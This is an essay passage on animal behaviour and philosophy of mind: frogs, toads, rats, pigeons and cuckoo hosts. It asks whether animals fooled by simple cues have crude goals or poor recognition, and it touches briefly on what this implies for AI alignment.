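Someone who hugs a friend's twin by mistake still wants to hug their friend. A reed warbler feeding a cuckoo may likewise have a rich goal (feeding its own young) but poor recognition. If so, experiments with dummies mostly measure perception, which is part of how an animal pursues its goals, and reveal little about the goals themselves.

The objection is hard to dismiss because a crude goal and poor recognition would both explain why an animal responds to a dummy. Philosophers have argued for decades about how to choose between these explanations, usually with a frog as their example.

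### The frog and the fly

Frogs catch flies by snapping at small, dark things that move. According to Texas Tech University's *How Do Predators Detect Their Prey*, a frog ignores a dead fly in front of it. If the fly moves, the frog turns its whole body, snaps it up and wipes its mouth. Frogs can do this as soon as they stop being tadpoles. The frog might be aiming at flies, at food, or at small, dark, moving things.

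The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued that evolutionary history can't settle whether a frog is after flies or after small, dark, moving things. He reasoned that if the two reliably occurred together where frogs evolved, snapping at one was as useful as snapping at the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* points out that the choice of description matters because each implies a different view of when the frog makes a mistake. A frog that snaps at a drifting seed has made a mistake if it was after flies, but not if it was after small, dark, moving things.

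The standard reply to Fodor is that natural selection depends on causes. A heart both pumps and thumps, but only the pumping helped our ancestors survive, so pumping is its function. This reply works for hearts because the thump is a side effect. In the frog's case, detecting small, dark, moving things and swallowing something nutritious were both steps toward survival, so neither is a side effect.

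Fred Dretske, who thought that an inner state represents whatever it has the function of indicating, found the same difficulty in bacteria. Some ocean bacteria contain tiny magnets that pull them towards magnetic north. In their home waters, this leads them down into sediment with little oxygen, where they thrive. A bar magnet held nearby can lead them upwards, where they die. Dretske saw no fact that would decide whether these bacteria have mistaken the way to the sediment or correctly followed the local magnetic field. Adding a light sensor would not help, because the state might then represent "magnetic north or dim light". In 1986 he proposed that a creature represents something definite only if it can learn any number of new ways to detect it, so that no fixed list of cues would account for its behaviour. He later dropped this requirement for representation in general, but kept it for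 representations that explain what a creature does.

Ruth Millikan looks instead at what the rest of the animal does with the signal from its eyes. The prey-catching system helped the frog's ancestors only when there was food where they snapped, so on her theory the signal means "frog food". Critics object that the ancestors also needed the food to be free of infection and no crow to be nearby, and it seems absurd to include all that in what the signal means to a frog.

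Karen Neander argues that selection can only favour a sensitivity that some ancestor had, and no frog's eye has ever been sensitive to nutritional value. She concludes that the signal represents something small, dark and moving. On this account, the frog can still make mistakes. For example, a frog with damage to the thalamus, a part of the brain, will try to catch an experimenter's hand or even its own limbs.

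| Philosopher | What the frog's signal represents | Is snapping at a drifting seed a mistake? |
|---|---|---|
| Dretske (1986) | Nothing definite, unless the frog can learn new ways to detect its prey | No definite answer |
| Millikan | Frog food | Yes |
| Neander | Something small, dark and moving | No |

Millikan's answer fits the view that a fooled animal has a rich goal but poor recognition, while Neander's fits the view that its goal is crude. But they agree about what frogs snap at and what kept the frogs' ancestors alive, so no further experiment with dummies would force either of them to change position. *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things* describes a consensus that none of the proposed solutions to Fodor's problem is convincing.

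These theories are mainly about what an animal perceives, whereas an end is closer to a desire. Paul Pietroski deals with desire more directly in a thought experiment about the kimu, imaginary colour-blind creatures. A mutation lets some of them see red, which they enjoy so much that they climb the nearest hill each morning to look at the sunrise. Their predators, the snorf, hunt in the valley at dawn, so the climbers survive and the mutation spreads. On Millikan's theory, the kimu's inner state represents a place without snorf, and she accepts this. Pietroski replies that if someone planted a red flag in a crowd of snorf, the kimu would eagerly join them.

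His reply is persuasive because a kimu might never have seen a snorf and might not recognise one standing in front of it. It is hard to see what it would mean for such a creature to want to avoid snorfs. The frog is a less clear case because it swallows its food and could in principle learn from that.

### How exactly a trigger can be mapped

Biologists know more about what makes a toad attack than about almost any other trigger of animal behaviour. In the 1960s the German zoologist Jörg-Peter Ewert began to study how the common toad catches prey. The toad turns towards a small moving object, stalks it, fixes it with both eyes and snaps, but it avoids large objects. To find out what counts as small, Ewert used a motor to move bars of different shapes past the toads.

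Toads distinguish prey from threats by how far an object extends along its direction of movement and how far it extends across it, rather than by its area. A black bar 2.5 mm by 10 mm set off vigorous prey-catching when it moved lengthwise, like a worm, and so did a bar 80 mm long with eight times the area. When the same bars moved crosswise, the toads treated them as a threat. The bar's colour, direction of travel and, within limits, speed made no difference to this distinction. The rule also holds for bars that move towards or away from the toad, although retreating bars are more effective. A small square, which is neither worm-like nor threatening, attracts toads more if it moves in steps, ideally one or two a second.

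Ewert's group then put electrodes into toads' brains and found some cells that respond mainly to the worm-like dimension and others that respond mainly to the threatening one. This finding does not settle what the cells represent. Neander would say the worm-selective cells represent a worm-like shape in motion, Millikan would say they represent food, and some philosophers would accept both answers.

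Toads are also quite good at reaching what they have seen. If a fence stands between a toad and a worm, the toad detours and aims accurately for a gap. It does this even when the gap is between two overlapping barriers at different distances, which it could detect only by judging depth. A simple stimulus triggers the pursuit, but the toad plans its route using a fairly good picture of its surroundings.

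### Showing the animal its mistake

A person who hugs the wrong twin will let go once they hear her name. This suggests testing an animal by giving it evidence of its mistake, while leaving the trigger unchanged, and seeing whether its behaviour changes.

Toads provide a weak version of this test. They gradually stop turning towards a dummy that keeps reappearing. Wang and Ewert report in *Configurational pattern discrimination in toads* that a toad that has lost interest in one worm-like pattern may respond again to a different one. All the patterns drew about equally strong responses at the start, so toads can see differences that don't initially affect their prey-catching. Wang and Ewert suggest that losing interest may keep toads from repeatedly approaching leaves in the wind or objects floating on water.

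Repetition alone can dull a response, so the toad may only appear to be correcting its mistake. A better test would compare toads that keep striking an inedible dummy with toads that see a real worm just as often behind glass. If both groups lost interest at the same rate, discovering that the dummy was inedible would have had no effect.

### Outcome devaluation

Outcome devaluation gives clearer results. In this test, experimenters spoil a reward and then check whether an animal still works for it. *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain* (Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson, 2005) describes the classic experiment, by Adams and Dickinson (1981). Hungry rats learned to press a lever for sucrose pellets. Some rats then received injections that made them ill after eating the pellets, while others had the pellets and the illness at separate times.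 When the lever was available again, the rats that had developed an aversion to the pellets pressed it less than the others.

The experimenters delivered no pellets during this final test. If they had, a rat could have learned from the test itself that pressing now led to something disgusting. Without pellets, it had to combine two things it already knew, that the lever produced pellets and that the pellets were now unpleasant. If the sight of the lever had simply triggered pressing, the illness would have made no difference.

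Rats can lose this sensitivity with practice, and then they press for food they would refuse to eat. *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior* (Bouton, 2021) reviews experiments on when this happens. Rats that could earn pellets only while a tone sounded were still sensitive to devaluation after about 1,054 rewarded presses, although about 360 can be enough to form a habit without a tone. Whether a habit formed depended on how predictable the reward was. Rats that earned a pellet during every tone formed a habit, but rats that earned one during only half the tones did not. Bouton suspects that animals attend less to what they are doing when the reward is certain. Unexpected rewards or new surroundings can make a habit goal-directed again.

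A rat can keep pressing a lever out of habit for a pellet it no longer wants. It hasn't mistaken the pellet for something else, since it refuses the pellet when offered one. Habit is a third possibility besides a crude goal and poor recognition, so we can't infer what an animal wants from its persistence alone.

Information can also affect one part of a behaviour without affecting another. Balleine and colleagues trained thirsty rats to perform two actions in order, such as pulling a chain and then pressing a lever, to get sucrose. Immediately after a session with sucrose, they gave one group an injection that caused illness. The other group got the injection six hours later, too late for them to link the illness to the sucrose. The next day, the rats injected immediately performed the second action less often than the other group, but the first action just as often. In a further experiment,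 rats cut back on the first action only if they had tasted sucrose again since the illness. An experimenter who watched only the first action might have concluded that the rats didn't care about the sucrose.

The test can also fail because the reward hasn't lost its value. In some human studies, most participants kept pressing a key for a snack they had just eaten their fill of. This looked like habit, but they might have wanted to take the snack home. *The evaluation of devaluation* (Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues, 2026) used money instead, and changed one of two rewards into a loss. Most of the 107 students then adjusted their behaviour, and those who didn't had often misunderstood the instructions. Experimenters should check that an animal has registered the change before they attribute a crude goal or a habit to it for carrying on.

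### Sign-tracking

An animal that learns that a light or a lever signals food will often approach the signal instead of the place where the food arrives. Psychologists call this sign-tracking. *Toward a Modern View of Pavlovian Conditioning in Applied Behavior Analysis* (Lewon and Domjan, 2026) recounts how Brown and Jenkins discovered it in pigeons. The researchers lit up a disc before each delivery of grain, and the grain came whatever the birds did. Within 160 trials, 68 of 70 pigeons had pecked at the disc.

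Williams and Williams then withheld grain on any trial in which the bird pecked during the six seconds of light. Ten birds trained under this rule from the start all began to peck, and only one of them stopped. Other birds, which had first earned grain by pecking, pecked slightly less under the new rule but continued for more than 1,000 trials.

The pigeons might not have noticed that pecking prevented them from getting food. Schwartz and Williams tested this in *The Role Of The Response-Reinforcer Contingency In Negative Automaintenance* by mixing two kinds of trial. Pecking cancelled the grain when the disc was red but had no effect when it was white, and grain came as often on white trials as on red ones. The pigeons were sensitive to the difference, but they still pecked the red disc.

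Poor recognition can't easily explain this result, because the light does signal food and the bird has some grasp of the penalty. One explanation is that the lit disc has become attractive in its own right, which would make it a very crude target. Another is that the bird wants only the grain but can't stop itself from pecking, much as people scratch an itch they know they should leave alone.

An experiment with rats gives some support to the idea that the signal itself becomes attractive. In *Nucleus accumbens core acetylcholine receptors*, Townsend, Amaya and colleagues (2023) trained rats with a lever that slid into the cage ten seconds before a food pellet arrived. The rats learned to bite and grab the lever. When moving it began to cancel the pellet, they moved it less and earned more pellets over the following days, but they kept sniffing and staring at it. This suggests they were still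 drawn to the lever even though they could restrain themselves. But sniffing didn't cancel the pellet, so the lever may have mattered much less to them than the food.

Morrison, Bamkole and Nicola (2015), in *Sign Tracking, but Not Goal Tracking, is Resistant to Outcome Devaluation*, trained 48 rats with a lever that signalled a drop of sucrose, then made half of them ill after drinking sucrose. When the lever next appeared, these rats went less often to the place where the sucrose used to arrive, but they did not lose interest in the lever. *Increased Goal Tracking in Adolescent Rats Is Goal-Directed and Not Habit-Like* (2020) reports the same pattern in adult rats. This is probably not because sign-trackers are slow to learn what made them ill, since in *Individual variability in behavioral flexibility predicts sign-tracking tendency* (2015), rats prone to sign-tracking learned to avoid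 the food just as well as other rats did, but still responded to a light that signalled it.

Longer training seems to change this. *Effects of Limited and Extended Pavlovian Training on Devaluation Sensitivity* (2020) found that sign-trackers approached the lever less after devaluation if they had trained long enough, and earlier studies with long training had similar results. Lever pressing for food tends to change in the opposite direction, starting out sensitive to devaluation and becoming insensitive. An animal may therefore ignore devaluation at one stage of training and respond to it at another.

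### Verdicts on the warbler and the beaver

Devaluation does not apply directly to a wild instinct. A warbler never experiences the benefit of having descendants, so an experimenter can't spoil that benefit. The experimenter can instead change the evidence the bird has.

When Davies and his colleagues showed warblers a stuffed cuckoo, the birds became much more likely to reject a model egg that looked the same as before. Their response to an egg therefore depends on more than its appearance, as we would expect if they wanted to keep their own eggs and had become less sure which eggs were theirs. The result does not prove that they want this, because they could simply be following the rule "reject odd eggs after seeing a cuckoo". The case would be stronger if several unrelated kinds of evidence had the same effect, including kinds that warblers' ancestors never encountered. Dretske's requirement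 that a creature be able to learn new ways to detect the same thing suggests the same test.

The evidence about chicks gives less support to mistaken recognition. Open mouths and calls clearly determine how much food the parents bring, because loudspeakers changed the amount. It is less certain that the parents aim only to fill mouths, since calls are normally good evidence of hunger and a parent that wanted to meet its brood's needs would respond to them too. Some warblers in Grim's study deserted cuckoo chicks, but this doesn't help much either, because a time limit on care doesn't show that they had discovered whose chick it was.

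It is well established that the sound of running water can determine where captive beavers pile mud. It is harder to establish whether they want to stop the leak or silence the noise. An experimenter could play the sound for weeks beside a pond whose level never fell. A beaver that wanted to hold back water might learn to ignore the speaker, while one that wanted quiet would presumably keep covering it. Wilsson's silent pipe partly tested the reverse case, a leak without the sound. The beavers ignored it, which favours the crude goal of silencing the noise, unless they didn't understand what they were seeing.

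Beavers' decision to build a dam looks more sensitive to its benefits. There are no dams on the lower Krutynia, which is noisy but already deep. This resembles a natural devaluation test, though a poorly controlled one, because a deep river may also be harder to dam.

### When the two readings predict the same behaviour

Sometimes no experiment could separate a crude goal from poor recognition. Suppose a warbler puts a value V on feeding its own chick, that feeding has a cost k, and that q is how probable the bird takes it to be that the chick is its own, given everything it can perceive. A bird with this rich goal feeds the chick if

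qV > k

A bird with a crude goal puts a value W on filling a begging mouth, and feeds the chick if

W > k

Let V be 10 and k be 3, and suppose that begging always sets q at 0.8. Then qV is 8, and a crude bird with W = 8 makes exactly the same choices, even if the cost of feeding changes, so a cuckoo can exploit both birds equally well. To tell them apart, an experimenter must find evidence that lowers q below 0.3 without altering the begging. The bird with the rich goal will then stop feeding, while the bird with the crude goal will continue. If nothing the warbler can perceive ever changes q, no such evidence exists, and both descriptions fit the bird's behaviour equally well.

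The descriptions may still differ on what would happen if the warbler became more intelligent. A warbler that wanted to feed its own young would get better at recognizing cuckoos and abandon them, whereas one that wanted to fill begging mouths would find more food for them and might even come to prefer the cuckoo. People who worry about advanced AI need to know which of these warblers a flawed system resembles, because greater capability would fix mistaken recognition but aggravate the problems caused by a crude goal.

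More intelligence helps only if the new knowledge affects the behaviour, and the rats that kept performing the first of two actions for sucrose show that it may not. Both outcomes occur in people, who let go at once when they learn that they have hugged the wrong twin but find a sweetener just as sweet after learning that it contains no calories.

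## Whether cleverer animals are harder to exploit

If hosts accept cuckoos because they fail to recognise them, species with better brains or better eyes should be harder to exploit. Egg rejection is the best test of this, because biologists have tried foreign eggs on about 200 bird species.

### Brains, eyes and foreign eggs

Avilés and Garamszegi (2007), in *Egg Rejection and Brain Size among Potential Hosts of the Common Cuckoo*, found that European bird species with larger brains for their body size rejected fewer badly matched eggs. They had expected the opposite. They reasoned that recognising a cuckoo's egg is mentally demanding, so cuckoos should have driven their hosts to evolve relatively larger brains. The comparison controlled for ecology, development and shared ancestry, which matters because related species tend to resemble each other and so are not fully independent evidence.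 Relative brain size had no relation to how often cuckoos parasitised a species or to how suitable a host it was.

Comparisons within a single species have found no link between brain size and egg rejection. *Egg recognition and brain size in a cuckoo host* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2020) tested female cinereous tits with either a well-matched egg or a blue model egg. The birds that rejected eggs did not have significantly larger brains than those that accepted them. *Head size does not predict egg-rejection behavior in Daurian redstarts (Phoenicurus auroreus)* (Zhang, 2024) reported the same result, using head size as a stand-in for brain size. Brains probably vary too little within a species for studies like these to detect a small effect.

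By contrast, Møller and Erritzøe predicted in a preprint, *Host eyes, brains and their brood parasites*, that parasites would more often exploit hosts with small brains for their size, and that hosts with relatively large eyes would discriminate better. They report that the sizes of eyes, brains and several brain regions were "consistent with these predictions". But how often parasites use a species also depends on where it nests and what it feeds its young, so a low rate of parasitism is weaker evidence of a host's skill than a rejected egg. They also expected more parasitism of hosts with an enlarged optic tectum, a brain region that handles vision, which seems to conflict with their other predictions.

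Eye size gives the refinement view more support than brain size does. Ausprey and Hauber (2021), in *Host and brood parasite coevolutionary interactions covary with comparative patterns*, used eye measurements from museum specimens of 750 host species, 42 brood parasites and 1,985 other species, and controlled for ancestry, habitat, diet and how each species forages. Among 75 hosts of parasites whose eggs match the host's badly, rejection rates were about 10 percentage points higher for each extra millimetre of eye diameter (95% confidence interval 5.7 to 14.2). Among 33 hosts of parasites with well-matched eggs, eye size made no detectable difference.

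Some of the apparent benefit of good eyesight may come from being big enough to lift an egg. Larger birds have larger eyes but also larger bills, and Luro and Hauber (2020), in *Avian diet and foraging ecology constrain foreign egg recognition and rejection*, note that a small bill or body may prevent a bird from removing an egg. When Ausprey and Hauber used eye size relative to body size instead, the trend in the first group had the same direction, but its confidence interval (0.5 to 120.9) only just excluded zero.

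Good eyesight in a host species may also lead the cuckoo to evolve eggs that match the host's more closely, so the host's advantage may be temporary. In ten species that the common cuckoo parasitises, the background colour of the cuckoo's egg matched the host's more closely where the host had larger eyes, though the speckling did not. Parasites may also target birds that see poorly. Hosts had slightly smaller eyes than species that parasites leave alone, and Hauber suggests in Popular Science's *Parasitic birds like cuckoos seem to target victims who can’t see well* that parasites do best with birds that are bad at noticing odd objects.

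The harm a parasite does may affect egg rejection more than the host's eyes or brain do. Medina and Langmore (2015), in *The costs of avian brood parasitism explain variation in egg rejection behaviour*, compared 198 species. Rejection was more likely to evolve where the parasite was large relative to its host and where its chick threw out all the host's eggs. Former hosts rejected eggs as often as current hosts did, so some birds apparently keep the ability long after they need it.

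### Crows, jays and magpies

The crow family is the strongest support for the idea that cleverness protects animals from exploitation. Crows, jays and magpies have large brains for birds and do well in tests of memory and problem-solving. In North America, 11 of the 15 potential hosts that weigh more than 75 grams reject at least 90% of badly matched eggs, and many of those 11 belong to the crow family.

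The rest of the family spoils the pattern.

| Bird | Where experimenters tested it | Badly matched eggs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Both North American magpies | North America | 100% |
| Eurasian magpie | Four European populations without great spotted cuckoos | 53–58% |
| Eurasian magpie | Eljovo, Bulgaria | 25% |
| Eurasian magpie | Uppsala, Sweden, and Seoul, South Korea | 0% |
| American crow | North America | 21% |

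Eurasian magpies are presumably about equally clever across Europe, but those that live alongside great spotted cuckoos reject more eggs than those that don't, which suggests that exposure to parasites makes much of the difference. House crows in India are a favourite host of a brood parasite, yet they accepted the chicken eggs and golf balls that an early experimenter named Dewar put in their nests.

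Most of the North American species are too big for today's cowbirds to exploit, because a cowbird chick could not compete with such large nestmates, so it is odd that they reject foreign eggs so well. One proposal is that a larger cuckoo or cowbird once parasitised them and died out when its hosts became too good at spotting its eggs. This is speculative, because the main evidence for the extinct bird is the behaviour it is supposed to explain, but it would fit Medina and Langmore's finding about species that are no longer hosts.

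These rejection rates also help test the incoherence view, which predicts that clever species will respond inconsistently. A species that rejects every foreign egg, or none, is consistent. Biologists have found rates between 20% and 80% in 36% of the European species they have tested but in less than 8% of the North American ones. Inconsistency seems to occur where an arms race is still under way, and the clever magpies of North America show none. This test is rough because a rate of 50% could mean that every bird responds inconsistently or that half the birds always reject and the other half never do.

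### Why brain size is a poor measure of skill

Defenders of the refinement view could reply that the comparisons measured the wrong thing. Logan, Avin and colleagues, in *Beyond Brain Size*, list nine assumptions that researchers commonly make when they use brain size to study intelligence. They include the assumptions that larger brains have correspondingly more neurons and that every region grows in proportion to the whole brain, neither of which holds across species.

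Breeding experiments show that brain size and learning ability can be only loosely connected. Researchers selected guppies for brain size and produced two lines whose relative brain size differed by about 15%. Cauchoix and Chaine (2016) recount in *How Can We Study the Evolution of Animal Minds?* that large-brained females did better than small-brained ones in a test of number learning. But Logan and colleagues point out that almost all the links between brain size and behaviour in these fish held only for one sex or in one kind of test. In another experiment, geneticists gave mice the human version of FOXP2, a gene involved in language, and the mice learned some tasks better although their brains were no bigger.

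Parasitic cuckoos, for example, have smaller brains than their closest non-parasitic relatives, but a relatively larger hippocampus, a region important for spatial memory. Cauchoix and Chaine add that the hippocampus tends to be larger in whichever sex searches for nests. A cuckoo needs to remember where the nests are and when their owners will be laying, and it can do this with a small brain overall. Logan and colleagues compare this to computer programs that play the board game Go, which improve with more hardware but may improve more with a better algorithm on the same hardware.

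To reject a foreign egg, a host must remember what its own eggs look like, see the difference, and be able to remove the foreign one. Total brain size is a poor guide to any of these abilities. The negative result from Europe therefore counts against the idea that general intelligence refines every goal, but it is little evidence about whether a particular skill refines the goal that depends on it.

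### A record of failures

The wider record of fooled animals is also not a random sample. Ethologists built dummies to find out what triggers a behaviour, and a dummy was informative mainly when an animal fell for it. They mostly studied fighting, courtship, begging and brooding in animals that are easy to watch in large numbers, such as sticklebacks and gulls. Popular writers then selected from the results. Wooldridge, for example, included the wasp that never changed its routine and left out the Peckhams' wasp that did.

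Researchers who study crows, parrots and apes, by contrast, usually want to know the most that these animals can do, so they design tests that give a clever animal a chance to succeed. Comparing the famous failures of gulls with the famous successes of crows would therefore suggest that cleverness protects animals from simple triggers, even if it gave no protection.

Despite this bias, the dummy experiments establish that many species have crude ends, because one clear case is enough for each species. But they cannot show what share of an animal's ends are crude, or whether that share falls as animals get cleverer. Egg experiments are better evidence on whether it falls, because experimenters report both acceptance and rejection, in species they didn't choose for being easy to fool. However, Yang et al. (2020) warn that some birds counted as accepting eggs were not deceived, like the redstarts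 that kept eggs they had recognised as foreign.

### Evolutionary traps and learning

Some failures occur without an experimenter, when a rapid change in the environment leads animals to behave in ways that harm them. Biologists call this an evolutionary trap, and Robertson and Blumstein (2019) define the term similarly. The animal still responds to a cue as it always did, but the cue no longer signals what it used to. Male beetles on beer bottles are one example. *The evolution of personality disorders* (2023) also mentions seabirds that eat floating plastic and insects that lay eggs on asphalt instead of water. According to National Geographic (2013), biologists expect a trap to work better the more it resembles a cue that was reliable in the past, especially if ignoring that cue used to be disastrous.

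An animal could escape a trap by learning, the mechanism the refinement view needs. Greggor, Trimmer and colleagues (2019) call this a common expectation in *Challenges of Learning to Escape Evolutionary Traps*. Learning is especially important because natural selection is often too slow to keep up with changes that people make, but several things can prevent an animal from learning to escape.

The simplest reason intelligence may not protect an animal from a trap is that the animal gets no second chance. *Win-stay/lose-switch, prospecting-based settlement strategy may not be adaptive under rapid environmental change* (2021) notes that some traps arise from a decision an animal makes only once in its life, so even an intelligent animal can't learn from the mistake and choose better next time. Other animals get many chances and still fail. In Crater Lake Apoyo in Nicaragua, people introduced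 a predatory fish called the bigmouth sleeper, which eats the young of the arrow cichlid. *The role of cognition in nesting* (2023) reports that the cichlid parents seem unable to learn how dangerous the sleeper is, and let it come perilously close before they react. Learning about one thing can also cause errors about another, as when nesting animals that have got used to people stop responding properly to predators.

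Fast learning can even create a trap. *Predator or provider?* (2022) describes a model of wild animals that meet both friendly and dangerous people. How fast an animal learns depends on the weight w that it gives to its latest experience. A simple rule of this kind is

new estimate = (1 − w) × old estimate + w × latest outcome

Suppose a friendly encounter counts as +1 and a frightening one as −1, and nine people in ten are friendly. The average outcome is then 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, so approaching people is worthwhile. Two animals both start with the correct estimate of 0.8 and avoid people if their estimate falls below zero. After one frightening encounter, a slow learner with w = 0.1 has an estimate of 0.72 − 0.1 = 0.62 and keeps approaching. A fast learner with w = 0.5 has an estimate of 0.4 − 0.5 = −0.1. It now avoids people, so it has no more encounters and never finds out that it was wrong.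 The slow learner would need six frightening encounters in a row to make the same mistake.

A reed warbler that has raised a cuckoo is worse off than either of these animals because it has no bad experience to learn from. A cleverer warbler would need to infer the mistake from indirect evidence, such as the chick's size or the shape of its parents. Animals can therefore learn from experience to avoid traps that hurt them soon and repeatedly, but many traps that affect reproduction do neither.

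### People

Humans are the most capable animals, and they too respond to exaggerated cues. *Evolution of the polycrisis* (2024) counts overconsumption of sugar as a human evolutionary trap. It adds that researchers who study people usually say "mismatch" instead of "trap", which may have kept them from looking closely at the cues that keep people trapped.

The best-controlled evidence comes from *Ultra-Processed Diets Cause Excess Calorie Intake and Weight Gain* (2019), by Kevin Hall and colleagues at the US National Institutes of Health. They had 20 adults live in a clinic for four weeks and eat industrially processed food for two weeks and unprocessed food for the other two, in random order. The meals offered on the two diets contained the same amounts of calories, sugar, fat and fibre, and people could eat as much as they liked. They ate about 500 more calories a day on the processed diet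 and gained 0.9 kg on average, and they lost the same amount on the unprocessed diet.

This shows that a change in the food itself can make people overeat, but it doesn't quite show that processed food is a supernormal stimulus. The participants rated the two diets about equally pleasant but ate the processed food faster, so its soft texture and calorie density may explain the result better than an exaggerated taste does.

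Unlike a gull chick, people can work out that a cue such as sweetness is a proxy for nourishment, explain this to others and plan around it. Some take drugs such as semaglutide, which imitates a gut hormone and reduces appetite. They are using their intelligence to weaken the craving itself, which is a very strong form of refinement. Knowledge alone does much less, so many people keep biscuits out of the house.

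Noticing a proxy also gives people a reason to resist it only if they care about what it used to signal. People resist sugar because they value their health. But most people who learn that sexual desire evolved because it led to children feel no need to stop using contraception, because they never wanted as many descendants as possible. A very intelligent creature may therefore understand exactly how its goals arose and still pursue them.

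Intelligence can also make the exploitation worse. Unlike gull chicks, which encounter a supernormal bill only when a researcher makes one, people make supernormal stimuli for themselves and for one another, and test which versions sell. Sohl-Dickstein describes an extreme outcome in which AI-generated stimuli tailored to each person become so absorbing that people lose the motivation to eat or look after their children. He lists this among the AI risks he finds at least as plausible as a misaligned superintelligence.

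Evidence from humans thus supports parts of both the refinement and independence views. Humans have many ends that no simple dummy would satisfy, and they can sometimes restrain their crude ones. But they still have those crude ends, even though they are better able to understand them than any other species.

### Do smarter creatures pursue their ends less coherently?

People who diet on Monday and order pastries on Tuesday might seem to bear out the incoherence view. Sohl-Dickstein's survey of 2023 is the main attempt to test that view on animals and people as well as machines. He recruited 14 scientists he knew, most of whom had done research in both neuroscience and machine learning. Four of them drew up the lists of AI models, non-human organisms, well-known people and organisations. Five ranked the entries by intelligence and six by coherence. (One person both drew up a list and ranked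 entries.)

The first group judged how intelligent each entity was, ignoring how well it used its intelligence. The second group got three versions of one question: how well a single fixed utility function (a score for every possible outcome) would explain the entity's behaviour, how well the behaviour fitted a consistent set of goals, and how far the entity was from being "a hot mess of self-undermining behavior". Sohl-Dickstein did not tell the rankers his hypothesis, shuffled the lists for each of them, and asked each person about only one of the two qualities.

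Smarter entities generally ranked as less coherent, but at the same judged intelligence, AI models ranked as far less coherent than living creatures. Sohl-Dickstein suggests that evolution may explain this gap, because greater intelligence persists in a species only if individuals use it to survive and reproduce. Some of the rankings were strange. At least one person ranked every organisation as more intelligent than every individual human, because organisations consist of humans. Only two of the five people who ranked intelligence put GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, above an oak tree.

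Critics have objected that an animal can look incoherent just because it can do many things. An amoeba can do so few things that nearly all of them fit the goal of staying alive. A person can turn on the heating and leave a window open, which looks self-defeating, while a thermostat never makes this mistake because it can't open windows. Clever animals also live in more varied surroundings and have more goals, so more of their actions seem inconsistent with each other, even if each makes sense in its context.

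The rankers may also have counted simplicity as coherence. An oak tree seems coherent because its behavior can be described briefly. But a dry oak in a box with a lever that released water would not pull the lever. A rat would probably learn to pull it, and in that sense the rat pursues water more consistently than the tree does.

The results for organisations may also partly reflect how the organisations were chosen. Organisations can become famous by being clever or by pursuing their aims consistently, and they rarely become famous without doing either. Among famous organisations, the less clever ones will therefore tend to be more consistent, even if the two qualities are unrelated in organisations generally. This explanation applies less easily to the animals, since an animal like the sea anemone wouldn't be left off the list for lacking both qualities.

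Even if the trend is real, it need not make smarter agents less effective. Sohl-Dickstein proposes that

effective capability = total capability × share of it applied coherently

An animal with a capability of 10 that applies 90% of it coherently has an effective capability of 9. One with a capability of 100 that applies only 30% of it coherently has an effective capability of 30, so it gets more of what it wants despite being much less coherent.

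Sohl-Dickstein presents the survey as a pilot and would like to replace opinions with measurements. For animals, he suggests finding the resource that limits them, such as food or time, and calculating what share of it goes to activities not directly linked to survival or reproduction. A larger share would indicate a less coherent animal. By this measure, a reed warbler that spends five weeks feeding a cuckoo is highly incoherent, because none of that work helps it reproduce. But the warbler is persistently pursuing a single end, and the measure does not distinguish pursuing the wrong target from having no target.

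## Why genes build in cues rather than concepts

A warbler that wanted descendants and understood how reproduction works would not feed a cuckoo chick. Natural selection has not produced such a bird, despite having had a very long time to do so. The harm done by errors and a short history with parasites explain part of this, but gulls, toads and people also respond to simple triggers, so the way genes build brains may provide a more general explanation.

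### The size of a genome

The neuroscientist Anthony Zador, in *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn* (2019), compared the information in the human genome with the information needed to describe a brain. The genome has about 3 billion nucleotides, the chemical letters of DNA. They come in four kinds, so each one carries 2 bits, and the genome can hold at most

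3 × 10⁹ × 2 = 6 × 10⁹ bits

This is less than a gigabyte, or roughly an hour of streaming video. The brain has about 10¹¹ neurons with more than a thousand connections each, which makes at least 10¹⁴ connections. Specifying where one connection leads means picking out one neuron among 10¹¹, and that takes log₂(10¹¹), or about 37 bits. A full list would need

10¹⁴ × 37 = 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits

That is about 600,000 times what the genome can hold, even if every nucleotide helped to describe the brain. Very small animals don't have this problem. The worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, and a complete table of its connections would take up about 90,000 of the 200 million bits its genome can hold (Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues, 2024, *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*).

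Zador calls this mismatch the genomic bottleneck. Since human genes can't list the brain's connections, they must encode rules for growing them. Such rules can be very short. For example, "connect to your four nearest neighbours" wires up a grid of any size.

Genes may have room for more than crude ends, because counting every connection separately exaggerates how much information they need to wire a brain. *Constructive connectomics* estimates that listing every connection in a mouse brain would take about 10 terabytes, but notes that real wiring is regular enough for a much shorter description. Zador himself uses the bottleneck to explain how so much behaviour can be innate. Closely related species of deer mice dig burrows of very different length and complexity, and a mouse raised by a foster mother of another species still digs like its biological parents.

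Shuvaev and colleagues tested how much skill a network can inherit from a compressed description of its connections. They trained an artificial network with about 600,000 adjustable numbers to recognise handwritten digits with about 98% accuracy. They also trained a much smaller network, with about 2,000 numbers, to generate the large network's connections, much as a genome generates a brain. A large network built this way recognised 94% of digits before it had any training of its own. When the description was compressed about a thousandfold, the network still got 79% right, compared with 10% for guessing. But the inherited connections slightly slowed the network when it had to learn to recognise items of clothing.

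A small genome can encode a lot of specialised skill, and presumably some fairly detailed targets too. But it can't encode most of what an adult animal knows about its surroundings. The animal has to learn that, and learned concepts are hard for genes to use.

### Concepts that form in no fixed place

Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, argued in 2022 that genes can't attach a fear or a desire directly to a learned concept. He began with the example of engineers who want an AI system to value trees. With enough training, the system's network will probably form an internal representation of trees. But nobody can write a program in advance to find it, because nobody knows which parts of the network will encode it, or how.

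Turner thinks genes face the same obstacle in a brain. People form their concept of death from experience, and it probably involves different neurons in each person. Genes can't build a circuit that connects those neurons to fear, because the neurons' location isn't predictable. He concludes the same about thoughts of one's family, of being cheated, and of someone's higher status.

The cells that carry signals out of the eye, by contrast, develop in predictable positions, so genes could connect them to a simple circuit that detects faces and produces pleasure. If Turner is right, built-in triggers must be things that a circuit can work out from sensory signals without much learning. The triggers that ethologists found, such as a red patch, a gaping mouth and the sound of running water, fit this well. Concepts such as "my own chick" and "a leak in my dam" would take too much learning to qualify.

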